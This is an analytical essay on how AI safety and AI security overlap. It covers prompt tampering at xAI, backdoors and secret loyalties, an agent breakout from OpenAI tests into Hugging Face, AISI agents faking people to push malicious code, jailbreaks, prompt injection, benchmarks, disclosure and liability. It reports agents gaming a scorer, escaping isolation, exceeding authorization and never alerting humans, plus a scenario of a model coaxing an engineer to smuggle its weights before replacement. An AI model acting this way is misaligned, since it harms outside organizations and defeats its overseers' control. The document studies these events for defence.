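The company said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

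Of these, only the extra checks could have stopped the change. Adding them is work for a security or operations team, which can make the live system reject any edit a second person hasn't approved. xAI evidently had a rule requiring review, but the system let someone ignore it.

Safety testers could have found the problem sooner by asking the live chatbot a few dozen ordinary questions every few minutes. At least one answer would probably have been about South Africa. The tests would have to run on the live chatbot, because someone who avoids the review can also avoid any tests attached to it. Publishing the prompts has a similar weakness, since outsiders can check the published text but not whether Grok is using it.

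xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Whatever it did after that incident wasn't enough to prevent another three months later.

The public still doesn't know who made the change in May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the personnel involved, and VentureBeat couldn't tell whether the cause was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment. Grok's reply to a user blaming a "rogue employee" isn't evidence, because a chatbot has no independent information about who edited its prompt.

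Whether an act counts as insider misuse also depends on authorization. If xAI's management had ordered the same edit, users would have seen the same replies, but it would not have been insider misuse. Controls on insiders protect a company from its staff, but they do little for the public if the people in charge want a model to push their views.

### Hidden loyalties

If an employee had tampered with Grok's training instead of its prompt, colleagues would have had no added sentence to find. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest kind of subversion is a political bias, which ordinary testing can find fairly easily. A back door is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A model with a secret loyalty would act for the attacker whenever it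 detected an opportunity, without needing a trigger.

It is already feasible to plant a back door in an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An outsider's documents have to get through the company's filters, but an employee who prepares the training data may be able to add them after filtering.

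Secret loyalties remain hypothetical. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the awareness of their situation, the intelligence and the agency to scheme for someone else. That now looks less reassuring, because a month later AI agents at OpenAI showed plenty of agency when they organized a break-in that lasted days, though nobody had planted a loyalty in them.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences, and a company would need both security and safety specialists to run them. Security staff would control access to the training systems and keep logs that nobody can alter. Someone would have to record where all the training data came from and screen it. Alignment researchers would examine the finished model for suspicious behaviour. The last defence, AI control, involves monitoring the model at work and blocking harmful actions in case those checks have failed.

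An AI system might also recruit a human insider. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) imagines Marcus, a co-founder and lead security engineer at an AI company, who has secretly grown attached to one of its models. The model expresses sadness that a newer version will replace it, and Marcus uses his administrator access to prepare a way to smuggle out its weights. Months later, the company finds that the model is badly misaligned and retires it. In a real case of insider betrayal, Robert Hanssen, a highly regarded FBI agent, repeatedly spied for the KGB before his arrest in 2001.

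### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents did harm from inside an organization without a human accomplice. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, covers the events and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information.

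On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private collections of code.

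About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative, and had never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use, but with more safeguards.

The test itself helped cause the behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

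OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think that most of them were primarily trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89, and a desire to help other agents in 21. The agents assumed that the scorer would read their records to check for cheating, but OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did so, so they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out illegitimately.

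The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognized the limits of the task. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to join the attack, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because that would be social engineering. But these concerns seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

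These findings are less certain than the numbers make them seem. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their investigation did not cover the attacks on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response.

OpenAI's timeline shows several earlier chances to stop the agents.

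| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes during training, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network during a test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the software service, which they had already taken over | Responders rebuilt the service and closed the hole they had found |
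| 7–8 July | Reached the internet by a different route | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | None listed | Contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests, made the connection and told the public |

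The staff who responded on 27 June had traced the activity to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time why this communication mattered. In early July, responders treated the problem as a vulnerability and repaired it competently, but they didn't change the agents' behaviour. Within two days of the repair, agents had found another way out.

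OpenAI later found that its training had encouraged this behaviour. Some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended, for example because a file was missing, and agents sometimes earned a reward by getting round the restrictions. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a misalignment procedure to its AI safety incident plan, which will specify which teams must take part and who can stop an experiment.

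### Other agents, and a lawsuit

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

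The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything, and they fit the definition of an insider more closely than OpenAI's agents do. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute shut down the tests within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting real-world harm, but cautioned that it couldn't yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

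On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety and security (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

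### Whether an agent can be an insider

Pistillo and colleagues argue that organizations should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as insiders. Models already run on the US military's classified networks, so they have authorized access. In experiments, models have sabotaged work, attempted blackmail and tried to copy their own weights, although Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. Most existing rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so a programme that vets and monitors employees may not cover an AI agent that can read the same files.

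The word "insider" fits OpenAI's agents only in part. OpenAI had given them a shared password for the software service, and in May they misused that legitimate access to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. But Hugging Face had given them no access. They got in by using passwords that its users had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in its systems, so from Hugging Face's point of view they were outside attackers.

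One objection to treating an AI agent as an insider is that it has no settled intentions. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, describes a model that traded on a confidential tip and hid its reasons from its manager. The paper concedes that one can explain such cases without assuming the model intended to deceive as a person would. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

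The official definitions survive this objection because they include people who do harm unwittingly. It is a stronger objection to the methods for dealing with insiders. Investigators who vet an employee look for debts, grievances and divided loyalties, and assume that the employee's character will change little from month to month. But an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on its set-up. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software from its commercial products.

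Agents also can't be held legally responsible. The prospect of dismissal or prison deters some human insiders, but nobody can sue an agent, so California had to sue OpenAI. Calling the agent a disloyal insider could help its developer, because it makes the company sound like a victim of its own product. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "insider" in court, but it doesn't affect whether the agent should have had the password.

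The most practical objection is that insider programmes look for the one employee who behaves differently from the rest, but misbehaving agents can be the majority. While the attack on Hugging Face was growing, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined it, so the agents that refused were the unusual ones.

The rule that two people must approve a dangerous step is also weaker when the approvers are copies of one model. If two employees each have a 2% chance of approving something they shouldn't, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve it 0.04% of the time. If two copies of a model have the same 2% chance but always judge alike, the second check adds nothing and the rate stays at 2%. Real copies sometimes judge differently, as the veto of the email shows. But a company can stop every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with its staff.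 OpenAI did this with the research model on 25 July.

Finally, the developer shapes an agent's behaviour through training. Unlike an employer who replaces a thief, a company that cuts off one agent and starts another from the same weights should expect similar behaviour. METR therefore wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

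Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Treating an agent as an insider helps an organization decide what the agent may access and who should watch it, but it doesn't help much in explaining why the agent misbehaved or how to stop the next copy from doing the same.

### Access limits, retraining or both

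If an agent is an insider, the remedy is to restrict its access. The Infosecurity Magazine article that said the models had not gone rogue recommends controls that companies already use for staff and software, such as giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and dividing the network into separate parts. Pistillo and colleagues also recommend testing agents before they get access, monitoring them continuously, and setting rules for when they lose access. OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' outside connections. It says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

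If training causes the behaviour, the remedy is to change the training. OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour during training, teach models to distrust messages from unverified agents, and set thresholds for intervening when a model starts to misbehave. Evaluators can also stop setting impossible tasks, and the British institute is adding checks that each of its tasks has a legitimate solution.

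Clearer instructions are easier to implement than either remedy but less dependable. The institute hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering, but OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified flaw, and many of them still looked for ways around the restriction.

The events of July are strong evidence for doing both. OpenAI's repair of 6 July failed within two days because agents kept searching. Retraining alone would also be risky, since OpenAI's later model Astra behaved well in the company's own tests but not in the British institute's. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says that even leading laboratories can't guarantee that a model will behave as intended in every situation. The British institute now holds that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

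Retraining also does nothing to stop a human insider, and the people who do it could plant a back door in the model or make it loyal to them. A company that relies on training to make its agents trustworthy therefore has to control who can change that training. Those controls should also cover the agents, since Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model.

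## Attackers who make a model misbehave

Even if a company vets its staff, limits what its agents can reach and controls who can change its model's training, an outsider may still be able to make the model do harm. The three main ways are jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. In each, the outsider acts deliberately, but the harm comes from the model's own behaviour. Security staff therefore face an adversary who often hasn't broken into anything, and safety staff have to explain bad behaviour that never appeared in their ordinary tests.

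### Three attacks, two kinds of repair

In a jailbreak, the user rewords a request or surrounds it with other text until the model answers something it would normally refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many different requests. Other jailbreaks work for only one or a few. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because a cyberattack takes many steps, and the attacker may want the model's help with all of them.

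Prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim, as the shoe retailer was. In another example, an attacker hides instructions in an email to make an agent forward the last month of internal messages. Anthropic describes this case in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its published report on how it tested the model. The attacker doesn't have to pick a target, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

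Data poisoning happens before the model has any users, and the attacker may never access the developer's computers, as with the edited medical answers.

Qi and colleagues classify all three as attacks on integrity. That makes them security problems, but each also has a fix that only people who train and test models can make.

| Attack | Where the hostile material is | What security staff would fix | What safety staff would fix |
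|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user's own request | Who can use the model, and how many attempts they get before losing the account | The model's willingness to help once someone rephrases a forbidden request |
| Prompt injection | A web page, email or file that the model reads | What the agent can read, send or spend without approval | The model's tendency to follow instructions from strangers |
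| Data poisoning | The training data | Who can edit the data, and the records of where it came from | The unwanted behaviour, by testing the finished model and retraining it |

Neither a security fix nor a safety fix is enough on its own. A security engineer could stop the email attack by removing the agent's ability to send messages, but the agent would then be of little use to a customer who bought it to answer email. A safety researcher could train the model to ignore planted instructions, but it would still follow some of them.

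Filters combine the two approaches. Anthropic trained its "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Writing the rules was safety work, since someone had to decide which answers were harmful, but the filter itself is a security control that blocks those answers.

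### Whether a jailbreak is a security flaw

People who say a jailbreak isn't a security flaw point out that nobody broke into anything. The user typed a prompt and received text, often with information that could be found in a library. Anthropic made this argument when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken its model Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

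In July 2026, Anthropic built the same reasoning into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could someone else obtain the technique?

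If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero, even though the model would do the same thing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

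Qi and colleagues count a broken guardrail as a failure regardless of how useful the model's answer was. They add that this kind of abstraction is basic to security thinking. Engineers protect a property without waiting to learn what each breach will lead to, and researchers who practise on today's guardrails will be better prepared when models can provide more dangerous information.

If a user gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, the sceptics are right to rate the answer as trivial, because it does no more harm than a library book would. But the same wording may also work for questions about nerve agents, in which case the user has found a serious flaw. The company can't tell from the lock-picking answer alone, so it has to try the technique on dangerous requests before it scores the report's severity as zero.

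The way companies sell models also supports Qi and colleagues. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. A customer who jailbreaks Fable may therefore get abilities that Anthropic meant only for customers it had vetted. This is very close to bypassing a permission check, which security engineers would call a flaw.

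The sceptics' case is much weaker for an agent that can spend money. Suppose an employer's travel agent software can charge the company card but is told to buy only economy tickets, and an employee talks it into buying him a $6,000 business-class seat. Unlike information he could find in a library, the seat isn't freely available elsewhere. He used his own login, so there was no break-in, but the employer has lost $6,000. If he cancels within the hour and the airline refunds the fare, the employer has lost nothing but would still want to know that the agent broke its rule, as Qi and colleagues would expect.

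The company can fix this by enforcing the fare limit in ordinary code instead of relying on the model. The employee can still get the agent to agree with him, but the code will reject any fare above the limit. The sceptics' argument then holds again, because the jailbreak produces only words. How much a jailbreak matters therefore depends heavily on what the company has connected the model to and what information the model has.

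In June 2026 this dispute reached the US government. CNAS reports that within days of Fable 5's release, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, the first time it had used export controls in this way. Anthropic then cut off all public access. The company called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. By July the model was available worldwide again.

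CNAS blames the lack of a settled process for judging how severe a jailbreak is. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to collect reports, reproduce the attacks and rate them on a scale similar to Anthropic's. An outside rating would be useful because Anthropic, which published its draft scale just after losing access to its market for a few weeks, has an obvious interest in low scores for narrow jailbreaks.

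### Which problems companies want to hear about

Someone who finds one of these problems needs a place to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They looked for each policy on the vendor's website, on the main bug-bounty platforms and through search engines, then coded what the policies said about AI and compared the results with real incidents and academic papers.

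They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and the rest gave little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI problems. The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of these problems.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
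| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but they suggest fairly clearly that vendors accept reports of something an attacker gained and are much less willing to accept reports of something the model said. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The first reason applies to a chatbot but not to the travel agent, whose session includes somebody else's credit card. OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's behaviour aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly.

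The second reason, that nobody can fix the problem, makes it sensible not to pay a bounty, since the company could keep paying for reports of the same problem forever. But the company should still want to know about it. Under Anthropic's draft scale, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise a jailbreak's rating.

Piao and colleagues also compare AI to a spell checker, which favours the sceptics. Nobody expects a spell checker's maker to stop it from correcting the grammar in an abusive letter. On this view, AI is new in that people expect the product to prevent harm. That's true, but AI companies encouraged the expectation by advertising their guardrails, which spell checker makers don't do.

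A company whose vulnerability disclosure policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws that researchers report. The coding tool Cursor had such a policy, and the company still fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. But a researcher couldn't have known in advance that the company would act on a report.

The policies match real incidents poorly. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Even if the database misses many attacks, bounty programmes could hardly be the main way to learn about the harms that most often reach the public. Piao and colleagues ask vendors only to track these problems through a separate channel, not to pay for reports of them.

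Several large developers already had such channels when the study ended in August 2025. Google ran a programme for abuse risks, and OpenAI accepted reports about model behaviour outside its bounty programme but didn't pay for them. Anthropic was one of the few that paid for jailbreaks, though only universal ones. It also has contractors watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

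Policies change often, with 205 AI-related revisions between 2018 and August 2025. The clearest change since then came in July 2026, when Anthropic opened a bounty programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent tricks that reveal a model's system prompt, because it publishes those prompts itself. Its bounty for attacks on another model, Claude Opus 5, was not yet ready that month.

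### How often prompt injection works

The most widely used measurements come from Gray Swan, a company that organizes contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American institutes, describe one contest. Gray Swan turned the attacks that worked on many models into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which an attacker tries to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or send money. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

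| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | Not given | 20.0% |

Claude models have become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a Gray Swan test, attacks on an earlier Claude model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

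As with the filter that missed one request in 1,000, an attacker who keeps trying succeeds more often, but the increase is usually smaller than simple arithmetic suggests. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be:

1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 38%

The measured figure was 20%. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others hard, so an attacker who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard one. Evaluators therefore have to measure the risk from a persistent attacker, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt figure alone.

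The number of attempts to use when measuring an attack's success rate depends on the threat. For someone worried about one hostile email reaching their inbox, the single-attempt rate is the relevant one. An attacker who emails a thousand agents succeeds if just one obeys, so the rate over many attempts is more relevant. If those agents all run the same model, however, the attacker doesn't get a thousand independent chances.

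A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date. In July, Anthropic reported a 15-attempt figure of 2.0% for Opus 5, and by September it had risen to 4.8%. The newer test included 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, but Anthropic had also begun testing with filters that pass some requests to an older model, so the attacks may not explain the whole increase.

Anthropic also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. It trains on 40 coding scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but the successes were unevenly spread, and it failed all 200 attempts in nine scenarios. A stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

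Anthropic then switched on probes, detectors that inspect what the agent has read before it acts. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three-quarters, to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, almost as many as before. Anthropic calls this test deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact set-up and would risk detection with each attempt.

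The same test showed a conflict between two safeguards. Fable 5.1 has a filter meant to stop customers from using it for hacking, and requests that the filter flags go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through it rather than through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A safeguard against misuse by customers therefore left them more exposed to outside attackers. The team responsible for misuse would have seen only that the filter was working as intended. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

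Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had worked by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

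The best published result is for web browsing. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and with the strongest safeguards, none did. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is excellent, but if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.2%. A spending limit is therefore still a good idea for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day.

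### Who is liable after an attack

When an attacker gets past a guardrail and someone is hurt, the developer can blame the attacker. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American court might agree if the developer had followed best practice, though they call the whole area murky. They add that the difficulty of defending a language model could itself help the developer, which can argue that the industry had no settled practice to follow. They quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who found it unclear what reasonable care would mean for the security of AI in operation.

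The counterargument is that the developer could have foreseen the attack. Under American negligence law, a company that omits a precaution meant to prevent a crime may be liable even if a third party commits it. For example, a landlord who leaves the lift's machine room unlocked after several break-ins can't avoid liability simply by blaming the next intruder.

Developers have supplied much of the evidence for this reply. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Seven vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues excluded some AI problems because they were expected behaviour for a model, which could weaken a vendor's defence if it later told a court that nobody could have expected that behaviour. System cards could help either side, because a table of attack success rates shows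 both that the developer knew attacks would sometimes work and that it tested carefully and told its customers.

To hold a company liable, the injured person normally has to show that it should have done something differently, as well as that it could have foreseen the harm. No developer can promise a model that resists every attack, so a claim that the company should have built one would probably fail. It would be easier to argue that the company should have made its agent ask the customer before paying strangers, because that precaution is cheap and already exists.

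The developer's defence is probably strongest for jailbreaks, where the person who broke the rule also chose to do the harm. It is weaker for prompt injection. If hidden text on a hotel's website makes an agent send the traveller's $300 deposit to a thief, the traveller did nothing wrong and the product followed an attacker's instructions. With data poisoning, the attacker may be impossible to find, but the developer chose the data and could have checked it.

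The company that deployed the agent may share the blame, since it often decides how much the agent can spend. The deployer and the developer could then dispute whether the spending limit or the model was at fault. A contract between them can settle who pays, but it doesn't bind the traveller, who could sue both.

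## Whether to keep the two apart or join them

A developer and a deployer, or two departments of the same company, can argue about whether the model or the spending limit was at fault. One way to prevent that argument is to merge AI safety and AI security under one manager, with one budget and one list of risks. Another is to keep them separate and improve communication between them. Engineers in older industries have developed methods for both, and the EU now has a single set of rules covering safety and security at the largest AI developers.

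### Reasons to keep them apart

The simplest reason to keep safety and security apart is that they require different skills. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list cryptography, network security and control over who can log in among the skills needed for security. Safety work draws on philosophy and cognitive science as well as computer science, and people with relevant experience often come from the trust teams of social media companies. Safety also needs a wider circle of advisers, because members of the public may have useful opinions on whether a chatbot's remark is offensive but probably not on how to store a password.

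This shows that a company needs both kinds of specialist, but not that it needs two departments. Surgeons and anaesthetists also have different training, and they work in the same operating theatre.

Another reason to keep the two apart is that safety staff usually look at failure rates, while security staff look at single successful attacks, and they work at different speeds. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want a rapid response as soon as someone reports a vulnerability, whereas a safety hazard may emerge years after release. A manager with one queue for both would be tempted to keep putting urgent leaks ahead of slower safety problems. But AI agents weaken this argument. When thousands of agents keep trying different routes until one works, a single success matters to the safety team too, and neither team can wait for a statistical study.

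A third reason to keep the two apart is secrecy. As with nuclear technology, separate organizations could share their AI safety research and keep the rest secret. But AI safety findings are often sensitive too. A paper on which wording gets a model to help with a nerve agent is safety research, but it also shows readers how to get that help. Whether to publish it depends on what a reader could do with it, which is hard to judge from the name of the department that wrote it.

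The most worrying risk of a merger is that the stronger field would crowd out the weaker one. Qi and colleagues warn that conflating the two can leave either "on the back burner". Britain's institute ruled out work on bias when it put "security" in its name, although it may already have been losing interest. But neglect also happens without a merger, as it did with attacks on medical devices. Separation may still help a little, because people are more likely to notice cuts to a department that has its own budget.

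Finally, distinguishing safety from security helps people who write laws and treaties. Negotiators had trouble telling the two apart in Chinese and Russian, and the same problem exists in Brussels. When the European Commission first used its new powers to question AI developers, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in French that the questions covered *cybersécurité* and *sécurité*, because *sécurité* alone can mean either security or safety. The code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI law is official only in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which offers machine translations. This argument supports careful definitions more than separate institutions, since a single body could define both words just as easily.

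### Reasons to join them

Harm often begins as a safety problem and ends as a security problem, or the reverse. A jailbreak is an example, because training a model to refuse is safety work and defending the refusal against attackers is security work. If failure would be catastrophic, Qi and colleagues want security strong enough to limit the harm even in the worst case.

The best reply to the case for joining them is that two professions can deal with the same event without merging. Police officers and ambulance crews both respond to car crashes, and this is not usually seen as a reason to combine them. They do need a shared emergency number and a rule about who is in charge at the scene. AI safety and security teams often have neither a shared channel for reporting incidents nor a rule about who leads the response.

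Another reason to join them is that handovers lose information. OpenAI's missed warning of 27 June supports this argument less than it first seems to, because the people who responded already knew about the agents' message board. A merged department would have done better only if someone who understood why it mattered had read the report and been able to stop the test. Teams within a large department also hand cases to each other.

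The strongest reason is that a fix on one side can weaken the other.

### When the two pull against each other

Like adversarial training, randomized smoothing can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, according to Qi and colleagues. This defence gives a model many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. They also cite research that found a trade-off between resisting attackers and coping with natural changes in the inputs. A car hardened against doctored road signs could therefore become worse at reading ordinary signs in an unfamiliar country.

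An invented example shows what the choice involves. A hospital's model misreads 5% of ordinary scans and 90% of scans that an attacker has altered. After hardening, it misreads 8% of ordinary scans and 30% of altered ones. If p is the share of scans that attackers alter, hardening reduces the total number of mistakes only when:

0.08(1 − p) + 0.30p < 0.05(1 − p) + 0.90p

This works out to p > 1/21, or about 4.8%. Few hospitals face that many attacks, so most would be better off with the original model if every mistake did equal harm. But an attacker may choose the scans where a mistake does the most harm, which would lower the threshold. The calculation needs both the safety team, which knows the error rates on ordinary scans, and the security team, which knows what attackers can do and how likely they are to try.

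Merging the teams wouldn't remove this conflict, since the hardened model would be just as inaccurate. But it would give one person the authority to choose and a reason to ask for both sets of numbers. Anthropic needed someone in that position for its hacking filter, which left customers more exposed to prompt injection.

Openness causes a different conflict, because details that help outside researchers may also help attackers. For example, if a company publishes which dangerous requests its model still answers, researchers can check its claims, but attackers can try the same requests.

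### Joint methods from older industries

Safety engineers faced this choice before AI companies did. Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach* calls a disjointed approach clearly inefficient because it causes a lot of rework, but describes the choice between a unified and an integrated approach as less obvious. In a unified approach, safety and security engineers merge their methods and documents, for example by adding malicious events to the list of hazards. In an integrated approach, the two groups keep their own methods and connect them.

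The best-known unified method comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, moved the focus of security analysis from threats to the structure of the system that lets a threat succeed. The reasoning is practical. A company can't do much about who wants to attack it, and it may never learn whether a loss was deliberate, but it can change its own system. The method, STPA-Sec, extends the STPA analysis that other researchers have applied to frontier AI. Applied to the shoe retailer's refund agent, it would go as follows:

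1. The analysts list the losses that the retailer won't accept, such as paying for shoes it hasn't got back or leaving an honest customer without a refund.
2. They describe the conditions that could lead to those losses, such as a refund going out while the shoes are still at the customer's home.
3. They draw a diagram of who controls what. A manager sets the refund limit, the agent orders payments, the payment system sends the money, and the warehouse tells the agent what has arrived.
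4. They look for harmful orders. An order can be wrong in itself, missing when someone needs it, given too early or too late, or kept up for too long or too short a time.
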